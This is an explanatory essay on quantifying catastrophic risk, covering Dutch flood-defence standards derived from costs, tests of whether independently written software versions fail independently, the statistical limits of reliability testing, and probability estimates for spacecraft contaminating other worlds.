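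In July 2026 the NRC also proposed a 553-page rule that combines 17 changes to licensing, siting and safety oversight. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC hopes to consider a final version around the end of the year. Regulatory Guide 1.174 gives a good reason to assess such changes together, because changes that are harmless separately could combine to weaken the same layer of defence.

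NRC will have fewer experienced people to do that. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its most senior staff (FedScoop, *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*). In November NRC published a rule that narrows the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which had drafted the first safety goals. *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that the committee would stop its regular reviews of safety research and lose its right to a reply within 90 days when it recommends a new rule. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless NRC receives significant objections by 17 December.

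## Dutch flood defences: a target derived from costs

On 1 February 1953 a storm broke the dikes of the south-western Netherlands in 67 places. The flood killed more than 1,800 people and did damage worth about a tenth of the country's yearly output. Until a few decades before the flood, Dutch engineers had built each dike to withstand the highest flood recorded there. The government set up a Delta Commission, which asked the mathematician David van Dantzig how high the dikes ought to be. In *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (1956), he calculated a final level of risk by weighing the cost of higher dikes against the damage they would prevent, whereas Britain's rule for reactors leaves that level open.

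### Every 21 centimetres halves the risk

In 1939 the engineer P. J. Wemelsfelder had studied fifty years of high tides at Hook of Holland, on the coast near Rotterdam. The chance that the sea would rise above a height h in a given year closely followed a simple curve, with constants c and α that he could estimate from the records:

p(h) = c × e^(−αh)

Adding x metres to a dike multiplies the probability of flooding by e^(−αx), however high the dike already is. If α is 3.3 per metre, 21 centimetres halve the probability and 42 centimetres quarter it. The reductions from successive height increases multiply, as in the product rule, so ten halvings take 2.1 metres. Hellman can't say what his ten halvings would consist of, but a dike builder can work out the cost of these from the height added.

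The weak point is the extrapolation from fifty years of tides to floods expected once in thousands of years. The highest floods on record were higher than the curve predicted, which suggested that an unusual type of storm had caused them. When Van Dantzig's colleagues looked only at storms that had followed similar paths, the height needed to halve the risk rose from 21 to 25 centimetres. In that case, 2.1 metres halves the risk 8.4 times, reducing it about 340-fold instead of a thousand-fold. Van Dantzig conceded that there were no grounds for assuming the curve would hold in the long run, but he had no reliable data from before 1888.

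### When another halving stops paying

His simplest model assumes that the sea destroys everything behind the dike if it rises above the dike, and nothing otherwise. Raising the dike by X metres costs a fixed sum I plus k for each metre. The annual probability of a flood falls from p0 to P = p0 × e^(−αX). If a flood destroys goods worth V, the expected loss is P × V a year. At an interest rate δ, a fund of P × V / δ would cover that loss for ever. So:

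total cost = I + kX + (p0 × e^(−αX) × V) / δ

As the dike gets higher, the building cost rises steadily and the expected loss falls by less and less. The total is lowest when one more metre costs exactly as much as it saves. Setting the derivative with respect to X to zero gives k = αPV/δ, and therefore:

P* = kδ / (αV)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a metre of height costs €40 million, the interest rate is 4%, α is 3.3 per metre and a flood would destroy €10 billion. Then P* is 1.6 million divided by 33 billion, or about 1 in 20,000 a year. Each halving costs €8.4 million, but its benefit keeps shrinking:

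| Annual flood probability, before and after | Future losses avoided, in today's money | Cost of the halving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 | €1.25 billion | €8.4 million |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 | €125 million | €8.4 million |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 | €12.5 million | €8.4 million |
| 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 40,000 | €6.25 million | €8.4 million |

The fixed sum I doesn't appear in the formula for P*, but it affects whether the work is worth starting and how much height to add at one time.

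If a flood would do ten times the damage, P* falls to a tenth, or about 1 in 200,000. The dike then needs another 70 centimetres, which costs €28 million. Some frequency–consequence lines use the same inverse proportion between harm and probability, but here it follows from the costs. The expected loss at the optimum stays at about €485,000 a year.

The formula gives no usable target if the loss is infinite. P* shrinks towards zero as V grows, and with an infinite V every further halving of the probability is worth any price, so no positive probability is low enough to stop at. Deriving a target for nuclear war or human extinction this way requires first putting a finite value on the catastrophe.

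Van Dantzig faced a version of this problem. He expected the loss to jump once a flood had covered so much land that the country couldn't afford to reclaim it. For still larger floods, his loss curve levels off where the nation could no longer exist. The loss there is finite, so the formula would still give a target, but he couldn't say how large that loss was.

### What the formula can't decide

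A target derived from costs also requires a monetary value for the lives a flood would take. Van Dantzig found that any price per life that seemed acceptable as a general norm would hardly raise the dikes, and he thought it made no sense to add one centimetre for the value of human lives. In one calculation he doubled V to cover lives and the disruption a flood would cause. By his formula, doubling V halves the permitted probability and adds 21 to 25 centimetres to the dikes. He wrote that the responsible authorities, not scientists, should choose the factor.

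The interest rate δ matters just as much, since halving it also halves P*. Van Dantzig saw no good reason why the safety of later generations should depend on the rate at a "rather haphazardly chosen moment".

The dikes of Central Holland were safe up to an average sea level of 4.25 metres. Using the most pessimistic reasonable value of every constant, he calculated a required height of 6.73 metres, though he thought about 6 metres was enough. That difference corresponds to roughly three halvings of the flood probability, so the model is much more reliable for choosing a height than for estimating the flood probability at that height.

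The economist Carel Eijgenraam later called Van Dantzig's solution "both incomplete and wrong" and, in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*, objected to how it handles economic growth. Van Dantzig's formula returns a dike to the same flood probability after each reinforcement, even though a flood would do more damage each time. In a later paper, *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas*, Eijgenraam argued that under some conditions the best policy keeps the expected yearly loss within a constant range, so the permitted flood probability has to fall as the country gets richer.

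If the damage from a flood grows by 1.9% a year, it doubles in about 37 years, and the permitted probability has to halve in the same time. Van Dantzig estimated that the sinking land and rising sea together raise the relative sea level by 70 centimetres a century, which cancels one halving about every thirty years. Just staying at the optimum therefore requires about six halvings a century.

### The standards in force since 2017

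The Delta Commission calculated an optimal flood probability of 1 in 125,000 a year for South Holland. The resulting rule required the dikes there to safely withstand a water level expected once in 10,000 years. In 2008 a second committee proposed making the standards ten times stricter. *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding* (Eijgenraam et al., 2014) found that the costs and benefits justified stricter standards in only three regions.

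The current standards, which took effect in January 2017, limit the probability of a flood rather than of a high water level. Each of 234 stretches of dike, dune or dam has its own limit, from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million a year. The government derived these limits from three considerations, according to ENW, a Dutch network of flood protection experts.

The first is a minimum for each person. Nobody behind the dikes should have more than a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of dying in a flood. The flood probability this allows depends on how deadly a flood would be and how many people would get out beforehand:

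permitted flood probability = 0.00001 / (share of those present who die × share who haven't left)

If a large, deep polder (low-lying land enclosed by dikes) floods, about 1% of the people present might die. The limit on the chance of a flood is then 1 in 1,000 a year if nobody leaves in time, or about 1 in 650 if 35% leave. In a small, deep polder that fills quickly, 10% may die, so the limit without evacuation tightens to 1 in 10,000 a year.

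The second consideration is a cost–benefit calculation developed from Van Dantzig's. It values each death at €6.7 million and adds €12,500 for every person affected. It uses a discount rate of 5.5% and the damage expected in 2050. Its result applies wherever it is stricter than the individual minimum. The individual minimum sets the standard for about a third of the stretches, and the cost–benefit calculation sets it for most of the others, where a flood would be especially expensive.

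The cost-based standard and the individual minimum can be far apart. Suppose the invented dike from before protected a small, deep polder where a flood would do only €100 million of damage, deaths included. Costs alone would justify accepting a flood about once every 200 years. The individual minimum allows one only every 10,000 years, which takes another 1.2 metres of dike and costs €47 million, to avoid future losses worth about €12 million. The Dutch have decided to pay such extra costs so that people in places where a flood would do little damage get the same basic protection as everyone else.

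The third consideration, the chance of many deaths at once, made the standard stricter on only six stretches, all in the south-west, where the big rivers approach the sea. If every stretch meets its standard, the chance of a flood that kills 10,000 people is about 1 in 100,000 a year. Officials compared the whole range of possible death tolls with reference values for other risks and judged the national total low enough.

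Dutch law sets no limit on the chance of a flood *somewhere* in the Netherlands. That chance is higher than the limit for the least protected stretch, which may be 1 in 100 a year, but lower than the sum of all the limits. This is because one extreme storm can threaten much of the country at once.

### Dividing the limit among causes and kilometres

A dike can fail in several ways, and the standard has to cover all of them. Engineers therefore use a risk budget. This is the usual one for dikes, applied to a stretch with a limit of 1 in 1,000 a year:

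| Cause of failure | Share of the budget | Permitted probability per year |
|---|---|---|
| Water flows or splashes over the top | 24% | 1 in 4,200 |
| Water seeps under the dike and carries sand away ("piping") | 24% | 1 in 4,200 |
| Waves or currents damage the outer slope | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| A slope slides away | 4% | 1 in 25,000 |
| A lock or gate fails to close | 4% | 1 in 25,000 |
| Piping at a lock or other structure | 2% | 1 in 50,000 |
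| A lock or other structure breaks | 2% | 1 in 50,000 |
| Anything else | 30% | 1 in 3,300 |

Designers may shift the shares if one kind of failure is expensive to prevent. But doubling or halving a share barely changes the size of a dike, and ENW considers a 24% share practically equivalent to any share between 10% and 50%. Van Dantzig's curve explains why this holds for water coming over the top, since halving that share requires raising the dike by only about one halving height.

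The causes aren't independent, since high water drives most of them. Dependence between a reactor's backup pumps made the danger greater than the product of their separate failure chances. But if overflow and piping tend to happen in the same storm, the chance of at least one is less than the sum of their separate chances, so a budget that adds up to 100% is conservative.

The longer a dike is, the more likely it is to have a weak spot somewhere, which engineers call the *length effect*. The effect is strong for piping, because the soil under a dike can change over a short distance, and weak for overflow, because the water level is much the same for kilometres. Suppose that, for piping, a 30-kilometre dike behaves like 30 independent one-kilometre pieces. To keep the total probability of piping failure to 1 in 4,200, each piece has to stay below about 1 in 125,000. For a three-kilometre dike,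 the limit for each piece would be about 1 in 12,500.

The new standards can be stricter than they look because they cover a failure anywhere along a stretch of flood defence. In South Holland they allow a flood probability of between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 30,000, while the old rule used a water level expected once in 10,000 years. ENW thinks the new standards are tighter in practice almost everywhere.

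Showing that a particular dike complies is harder. When ENW wrote its guide in 2016, engineers could calculate probabilities for only a few kinds of failure, so they often checked a typical cross-section against simpler rules. For piping, they had long used a rule from 1910 that was based on the failure of brick dams in India and not explicitly linked to any probability. A dike that passed the old rule may therefore fail a new assessment even if the dike hasn't changed. A dike's record can also count in its favour, because one that has held back an extreme flood is less likely to have the weaknesses that engineers had to allow for.

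### 230 kilometres out of 1,400

All the main flood defences must meet the 2017 standards by 1 January 2050, and about 1,400 kilometres of dike need reinforcement. In a letter to parliament in January 2026, the infrastructure minister reported that 230 kilometres complied after ten years of work (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, *Stand van zaken op verschillende onderwerpen binnen het waterveiligheidsdomein*, 2026). That is an average of 23 kilometres a year, and finishing on time would take nearly 50. The minister also acknowledged that costs are rising faster than inflation and that projects have missed milestones.

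Progress looks worse when measured by kilometres of flood defence than by people protected. The Deltaprogramma, the national plan for flood safety and fresh water, reports that 80% of people already had the minimum individual protection in 2020. But the plan's English edition, the Delta Programme, estimates that its measures will cost €38 billion between 2015 and 2050, plus or minus €4 billion, against a budget of €29 billion. The province of South Holland gives similar figures, €40 billion needed and €28 billion available, according to Omroep Archipel's *Provincie vraagt Rijk om oplossing voor tekort van 12 miljard euro*.

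The government's delta commissioner, Co Verdaas, went further in September. He said that all spending on water, now about 1% of national income, would have to at least double, and that even this wouldn't prevent all the damage from climate change (DutchNews.nl, 2026).

A problem with deriving a target from costs is that the target loosens as costs rise. In Van Dantzig's formula, if a metre of dike becomes twice as expensive and nothing else changes, the optimal flood probability doubles. Dutch law doesn't adjust the standards automatically. The government reviews them every twelve years, so the permitted flood probabilities can't rise with each year's building prices.

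### Dikes that fall below the standard again

A dike's flood probability starts to rise as soon as it has been reinforced, and keeps rising until the next reinforcement, because the dike ages and sinks while the water it has to hold back rises. The law therefore sets an alert value, stricter than the limit, to leave time for the work before the flood probability exceeds the limit.

The sea may rise faster than Van Dantzig expected. His estimates of the halving height imply that one metre of sea-level rise makes overflow 16 to 27 times as likely, which cancels four to five halvings. The minister doesn't expect sea-level rise to lead to new standards, but says that meeting the current ones may take more investment.

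New knowledge can change whether a dike meets its standard, in either direction. The latest review found grounds to consider changing the standards for 36 stretches. On the island of Schiermonnikoog, the ministry plans to relax the limit from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, which would make most of a planned reinforcement unnecessary. The ministry argues that the earlier calculations were too pessimistic about people reaching safety in time, and that unnecessarily strict standards take money away from dikes that urgently need it.

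That argument is sound if the new assumptions are right, but it makes safety depend less on the dike and more on evacuation. If a standard assumes that 90% of people reach safety and only half do, the risk to each person is five times the intended level, even though the dike still meets the standard.

Some standards also depend on the reliability of another structure. The ministry wants to relax the limit for a dike along the Hollandsche IJssel from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 1,000, partly because the storm surge barrier on that river closes more reliably than before. The relaxed limit is justified only as long as the barrier stays that reliable. In 2025 two of the country's six storm surge barriers didn't meet their legal requirements, according to EenVandaag's *Onderhoud stormvloedkeringen loopt achter en dat leidt tot zorgen*. An adviser at the national water agency blamed overdue maintenance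 and said the agency had since made repairs and was watching the barriers more closely.

The Maeslant barrier near Rotterdam may fail to close once in 100 attempts. If it had to close once every ten years, it would fail about once in 1,000 years. If a higher sea level meant it had to close every year, it would fail about once a century, even though it was just as reliable at each closure. IamExpat's *22bn euros is bare minimum for Dutch flood safety, report warns* says that Verdaas's review calls for planning to start soon on the barrier's replacement.

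## Redundant software: testing whether backups fail independently

A computer controls when the Maeslant barrier closes, and software also helps fly airliners and shut down reactors. Unlike a spare pump, which is useful if the first wears out, a second copy of a program contains the same mistakes as the original. A software backup therefore has to be a different program. In *N-version programming*, an idea from the late 1970s, separate teams write N programs from the same specification. The system runs all of them and uses the majority output.

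If two versions each fail on one input in 1,000, and do so independently, adding the second is worth ten halvings of the risk.

By the mid-1980s, Airbus was using two programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310, and Swedish State Railways was using two to control signals around Gothenburg. But nobody had run an experiment designed to test whether separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson reported one in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

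### Twenty-seven versions of one program

John Knight at the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson at the University of California, Irvine, asked 27 students, nine in Virginia and 18 in Irvine, to each write a program for an imaginary anti-missile system. The program reads a set of radar echoes, checks them against fifteen conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same mistakes from every program.

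Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million simulated cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. The programs were reliable. Six never failed, the worst failed on just under 1% of cases, and the average program failed about seven times in 10,000.

More than one version failed in 1,255 of the million test cases. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such cases. Chance can't explain a tenfold excess in so many tests. Eight versions failed together in two of the cases.

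The total hides large differences between pairs. In each pair below, one program came from Virginia and the other from Irvine:

| Versions | Failures of each | Failures together | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 20 | 323 and 936 | 323 | 0.3 |
| 3 and 20 | 2,297 and 936 | 325 | 2 |
| 6 and 22 | 1,149 and 9,656 | 15 | 11 |

Whenever version 8 failed, version 20 failed too, so adding version 20 as a backup for version 8 would have achieved nothing. Versions 6 and 22 failed almost independently. Someone ordering two programs would have had no obvious way to tell which kind of pair they were getting.

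About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program, and these shared faults were mostly misunderstandings. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The programmer with the most experience of this kind of software made several of the same mistakes as the others.

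Knight and Leveson concluded that the independence assumption was false for this program and might or might not hold for others. They didn't claim that N-version programming fails, but they advised against using it where lives are at stake until there was more evidence.

### The dispute

The main critic was Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), one of the originators of N-version programming. He and three former students argued that the experiment had measured a casual classroom exercise. The student programmers had worked alone, with no required method, from a six-page specification. The critics preferred a later UCLA study, in which six teams wrote a flight-control program in six languages under strict rules. The teams removed 82 faults before the programs were accepted, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

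Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the published UCLA papers contained no test of independence. Counting identical faults can't replace such a test, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They also said that the 64-page UCLA specification told the programmers which algorithms to use, and so left little room for different designs. In a separate study of eight versions, Leveson and a colleague had found that even extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults that cause joint failures. The people who write the tests may share the programmers' misunderstandings.

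The critics had a better point about what counts as a failure. Knight and Leveson counted a voting system as failed whenever most of its versions failed, even if their wrong answers differed. Mark Joseph, one of the former students, objected that such a system gives a wrong result only if the wrong answers match. Knight and Leveson replied that by this standard a program that never gave an answer would be perfectly reliable. That answers the objection for an aircraft, which has to keep flying. But the signals in Gothenburg turned red when their two programs disagreed, so only matching errors were dangerous there.

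The best support for the original result came from a NASA study. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* used 20 programs from four universities, and its team included John Kelly, another of the critics. According to Knight and Leveson, the study also found that the versions did not fail independently.

Voting still helped in both experiments. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a majority vote among three versions failed on about 4 inputs in 100,000, compared with 70 in 100,000 for a single version, an 18-fold reduction, or about four halvings. If the versions had failed independently, voting would have reduced the failure rate more than 600-fold, or about nine halvings. NASA's programs improved about 30-fold, from 6 failures in 1,000 to 2 in 10,000. In an earlier experiment by Kelly, voting reduced the failure rate only from 27% to 20%,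 but he may have chosen unusually difficult inputs.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

David Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published a model in 1985 that explains why programs fail together even if their authors never meet. Some inputs are harder to handle than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written version fails on input x, and let p be the average of θ(x) over all the inputs the system will receive. If two people write their versions separately, the probability that both fail on input x is θ(x) squared. Averaging over the inputs gives:

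probability that both fail = average of θ(x)² = p² + variance of θ(x)

The p² term is the probability that both versions would fail if their failures were independent, and the variance measures how unevenly difficulty is spread across inputs. Because a variance can't be negative, two versions written in the same way do no better on average than independent ones would, and they match them only if every input is equally hard.

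Suppose each version has a one in ten chance of failing on the 1% of inputs that are hard, and never fails on the other 99%. A single version then fails on 0.01 × 0.1 of all inputs, or one in 1,000. Both versions fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. If their failures were independent across all inputs, both would fail on only one in a million, so nearly all of the joint failures come from the variance in difficulty between inputs. Adding the second version reduces the risk tenfold instead of a thousandfold.

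| How the difficulty is spread | One version fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Every input defeats one version in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1% of inputs defeat one version in ten | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% of inputs defeat every version | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

A mistake in the specification belongs in the last row, because every team will faithfully build it into its program.

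Knight and Leveson's counts fit the model. An average pair of their versions failed together on about 13 inputs in a million. If the versions had failed independently, the rate would have been p², or half an input in a million. When one version failed, the chance that a second also failed was about 2%. This is similar to a beta factor of 2% for reactor pumps, but extra versions may keep helping where extra pumps don't. In the example with 1% hard inputs, a third version reduces the chance that every version fails by another factor of ten, though it would not reduce it at all if every version failed on all the hard inputs.

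In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to teams that deliberately work in different ways. If method A and method B find different inputs difficult, the formula becomes:

probability that both fail = pA × pB + covariance of θA(x) and θB(x)

Covariance is negative when the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the two versions then fail together less often than independence predicts. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard for each method, and each version again fails on its hard inputs one time in ten. If the two sets of hard inputs do not overlap, the versions never fail together. If 1% of the inputs that are hard for method A are also hard for method B, both versions fail on one input in a million, as independence predicts. If the sets are identical, both fail on one in 10,000.

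The practical advice is to force the teams to work differently, not just separately. But nobody can look up the covariance for two programming methods, and measuring it for rare failures takes as much testing as measuring the reliability of the whole system. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, are confident only that different designs bring some gain over a single version.

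Cost used to limit such experiments, since N versions cost roughly N times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions again now that language models write programs cheaply. If one model writes all the versions, they will probably tend to fail on the same inputs.

### How much testing can prove

If nobody can assume independence, the remaining option is to test the complete system. Suppose it runs for n hours without failing. If its true failure rate is p per hour, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn). The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

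e^(−pn) = 0.05, so p = 3.0/n

After 3,000 hours of testing without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 hours. Reaching the same confidence for the aviation target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

Running many copies at once shortens the wait, but not enough. The world's airlines fly about 80 million hours a year, so even if every airliner used the same program, they would need nearly 40 years without a failure. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. With 10,000 copies being tested, the first failure would take 114 years on average to appear.

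Redundancy doesn't get around the limits of testing. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) considers three versions of a program that each fail on one input in a million and receive one input a second. If they fail independently, a majority vote fails about once in 100 million hours. Without that assumption, the probability of failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. To show that the whole system fails less than once in a billion hours, testers would have to show that every pair of versions fails together less often than that, which would again take hundreds of thousands of years.

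*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches the same limit by a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. For someone who starts out knowing nothing about the failure rate, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Anyone who is confident after that test that the program will run for a million hours must be relying almost entirely on what they believed beforehand. A company's good record doesn't justify such a strong prior belief, because no company has built enough similar programs of proven reliability.

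One solution is to rely less on the software. Under British guidance for nuclear plants in the early 1990s, assessors could never assume that a safety program fails less than once in 10,000 demands. By the 3/n rule, 30,000 demands without a failure support a claim of that failure rate with 95% confidence. The plant then needs different kinds of safeguards to provide the rest of the risk reduction. The airliner certification guidelines of the time described good development practice instead of setting a numerical limit for software errors, because no available method could show that a program met such a limit.

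### Why each repair takes longer to find

Debugging is a series of partial risk reductions, since each repaired fault makes a program a little safer. Butler and Finelli analyze an earlier NASA experiment in which testers removed faults from a program one at a time. The probability of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as the testers worked through the first six faults. Butler and Finelli fitted a line to these data, and it shows each repair cutting the failure rate by a factor of about four. By that trend, 23 repairs would be enough for a flight-control program to meet their strict target.

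If each repair makes failures four times rarer, the next failure takes four times as long to appear. At ten inputs a second, testers would wait about 340,000 years for the last of the 23 faults alone. (This matches the earlier figure by coincidence.) A larger gap requires only a few more repairs, but the time needed to find the last fault grows in proportion to the gap.

In one study of large computer systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Fixing any one of these faults hardly changes the program's reliability, and might introduce one that causes errors more often.

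Littlewood and Strigini also examine the staged approach in general. Designers of ordinary machines can replace the weakest part, test the new one thoroughly and leave the machine in service until it has a convincing record. Repeating this could make an ordinarily reliable product extremely reliable, but only if improving a part reliably improves the whole. Even in a mechanical structure, strengthening one part can shift the strain to another that wasn't designed for it. In some large programs, reliability levelled off after many years of repairs because the next repair was as likely to do harm as good.

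### When a better system replaces a proven one

Each stage in a long series of improvements creates a new system with almost no record. An old reactor protection system may have worked for twenty years, while its replacement has passed a few hundred tests. Regulators often accept an argument that the new system is no worse than the old one. In the United States, a medical device can get simplified approval if it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, and French railway law requires that changes not reduce safety.

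Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, use *conservative Bayesian inference* to work out how strong such an argument is. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, which few assessors could honestly supply. In the conservative method, the assessor makes only a few statements they can defend. The calculation then uses whichever set of beliefs consistent with those statements gives the worst result.

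Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails on at most one demand in 1,000, and 90% sure that the new system is no worse. The table shows the expected probability that the new system fails on a demand after it has passed a given number of tests. The first column of results leaves out the old system and assumes no prior knowledge of the new one. The other two give the worst case.

| Tests passed | New system's tests alone | Tests and old system's record | As before, with a 50% chance that the old system has no faults |
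|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 11% | 11% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 0.51% | 0.47% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.036% |
| 10,000 | 0.010% | 0.10% | 0.0037% |

The old system's record helps most at the beginning, when ten successful tests would be weak evidence on their own. But in the third column the result never falls below 0.1%, however many tests the new system passes. The assessor said only that the old system fails on *at most* one demand in 1,000 and that the new one is *no worse*. Both statements are true if both systems fail on exactly one demand in 1,000, and the method always allows for that. To get a lower result, the assessor has to say something more favourable about the old system, for instance that it may have no faults.

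If each system in a programme of successive upgrades is shown only to be "no worse" than the one before, the proven risk can never fall below the bound for the first system. Confidence also falls with each upgrade. If ten upgrades each have a 90% chance of being no worse, and the doubts are independent, there is only a 35% chance that none of them made things worse. A programme that claims ten halvings of risk therefore needs direct evidence of improvement along the way.

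Littlewood and colleagues show that assessors are too optimistic if they start with the same beliefs about the new system as they held about the old one and then update them with the new tests, even if they are certain that the new system is no worse. In one example, the old system is expected to fail about once in 1,000 demands, and the new one passes 100,000 tests. Reusing the old beliefs gives an expected failure rate of about 1 in 112,000 for the new system, while the conservative method gives 1 in 38,000.

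The shortcut gives too little weight to the possibility that the new system is mediocre. Passing the tests rules out a terrible system, which would have failed them, but a mediocre one could have passed by luck. Being sure that the new system is no worse than the old one doesn't rule out mediocrity either, because the old one may be terrible.

Evidence that a new system is no worse than the old one can also be of little use if the assessor is not sure of it. An assessor who is certain needs 100,000 successful tests to claim a failure probability of 1 in 38,000, while a standard calculation that ignores the old system needs 175,000 to reach 99% confidence. But at 90% certainty, the conservative method supports a claim of only about 1 in 8,800 after 100,000 tests. The standard calculation would support that claim after about 40,000.

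Littlewood and colleagues know of no case where anyone has quantified their confidence that a replacement is no worse than what it replaces. They suggest basing such an estimate on evidence such as how often past repairs of similar software succeeded. The estimate also has to cover the system's surroundings. The Ariane 5 rocket reused the guidance software of Ariane 4, which had a good record, but on its first flight in 1996 the new rocket's faster sideways motion produced a number too large for the program to handle. The backup unit ran the same program and failed the same way, and the rocket was lost within a minute.

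Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, later applied the method to this kind of reuse as well. They consider claims that a system is "proven in use" or "stress-tested", where the evidence comes from a different system or environment. They calculate how confident an assessor can be that the risk is below a stated limit, which is closer to what a regulator asks for than an expected value is.

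*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) removes another assumption, also made by the 3/n rule, that tests are independent. Successive inputs to a real system are often nearly the same, so a program that handles one will probably handle the next. Ten thousand such tests may provide only as much evidence as a few hundred independent ones. The conservative method lets assessors state how much they doubt that the tests are independent, and weakens the conclusion accordingly.

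## Spacecraft contamination: multiplying factors that are poorly known

Since the 1960s, space agencies have multiplied a chain of factors, some of them uncertain 1,000-fold or more, to estimate the risk that a spacecraft will carry living microbes to another world. They can't run millions of trials and count the failures, as engineers can with a program, because such missions are rare, a distant ocean would be hard to check afterwards, and a single contamination might be permanent.

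Contamination would probably harm science rather than people. A later mission looking for alien life might find bacteria from a clean room in California. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty requires countries to avoid "harmful contamination" of other worlds. Jupiter's moon Europa is a particular concern because it probably has a global ocean under its ice. The National Academies warned in 2000 that one surviving organism could spread through the entire ocean.

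### The Sagan–Coleman formula

In 1965 the astronomer Carl Sagan and the physicist Sidney Coleman published an estimate for missions to Mars. In its simplest form:

probability of contamination ≈ m × Pg

Here m is the number of living organisms the spacecraft is expected to release, and Pg is the probability that any one of them survives, multiplies and spreads.

The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), the international scientific body that sets policy on contamination, discussed the work before publication. In 1964 it accepted a limit of 1 in 10,000 for each spacecraft landing on a planet. According to the National Academies, the historical literature doesn't record why. In 1966 COSPAR added a limit of 1 in 1,000 on the total probability of contaminating Mars during a quarantine period. A NASA official then turned this limit into a risk budget by giving each American mission its own allowance.

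As the National Academies pointed out in 2006, once the permitted probability is fixed, the estimate of Pg determines how clean a spacecraft must be. For the Viking landers, which reached Mars in 1976, NASA's limit was 1 in 10,000. In 1970 a scientific panel had put Pg at 3 in a billion, with less than one chance in 1,000 that it was above 1 in 10,000. The panel's best estimate would have let a lander release about 33,000 living organisms, while its upper figure would have allowed only one. NASA chose a Pg of 1 in a million, which allowed 100 organisms and meant sterilising the whole lander with heat.

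Viking found the Martian soil harsher than expected, and a new committee lowered Pg to less than 1 in 10 billion for the top six centimetres of soil away from the poles. National Academies' *Excerpts from the 1978 Report* shows that this figure was itself a product of six rough estimates:

| What a microbe would need | Estimated probability, at most |
|---|---|
| Usable liquid water | 1 in 100 |
| Ability to survive repeated freezing and thawing | 1 in 10 |
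| Shelter from ultraviolet light | 1 in 10 |
| Suitable organic compounds | 1 in 100 |
| No powerful oxidants in the soil | 1 in 1,000 |
| Ability to live without oxygen | 1 in 10 |

The committee recommended the number "reluctantly", because it knew of no quantitative basis for turning "extremely low" into a probability. At least two of the six factors depend on each other. Oxidants destroy organic compounds, so soil without oxidants is more likely to contain organic compounds. If such soil always contained them, the two factors together would be 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, and Pg would be 100 times higher.

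COSPAR later replaced the probability for Mars with limits on the number of spores a spacecraft may carry. But Olsson-Francis, Sephton and colleagues (2025) note that planners still use the probabilistic approach for missions such as Europa Clipper, NASA's current mission to study Jupiter's moon Europa. The limit for Europa and other icy moons is a 1 in 10,000 chance of contamination per mission.

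### From the clean room to Europa's ocean

For Europa, a committee in 2000 expanded the formula into a longer chain. Grouping its factors gives:

expected contaminants = microbes at launch × share that survive the flight × share that survive on arrival × chance of reaching liquid water × chance of growing there

**Microbes at launch.** NASA JPL's *Biological Cleanliness* estimates that Europa Clipper carried fewer than 350,000 bacterial spores when it launched in October 2024. NASA's standard test counts only spores that survive heating and then grow in a laboratory, and biologists have grown fewer than 1% of the kinds of single-celled organisms found in nature. Planners therefore multiply the spore count to allow for everything the test misses. An older conversion uses 60,000 living organisms per spore, while newer data suggest about 1,200. A count of 350,000 spores could therefore represent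 21 billion organisms or about 420 million.

**Survival in flight.** Vacuum and radiation kill many of the microbes during a journey of several years, though those inside the spacecraft have some protection.

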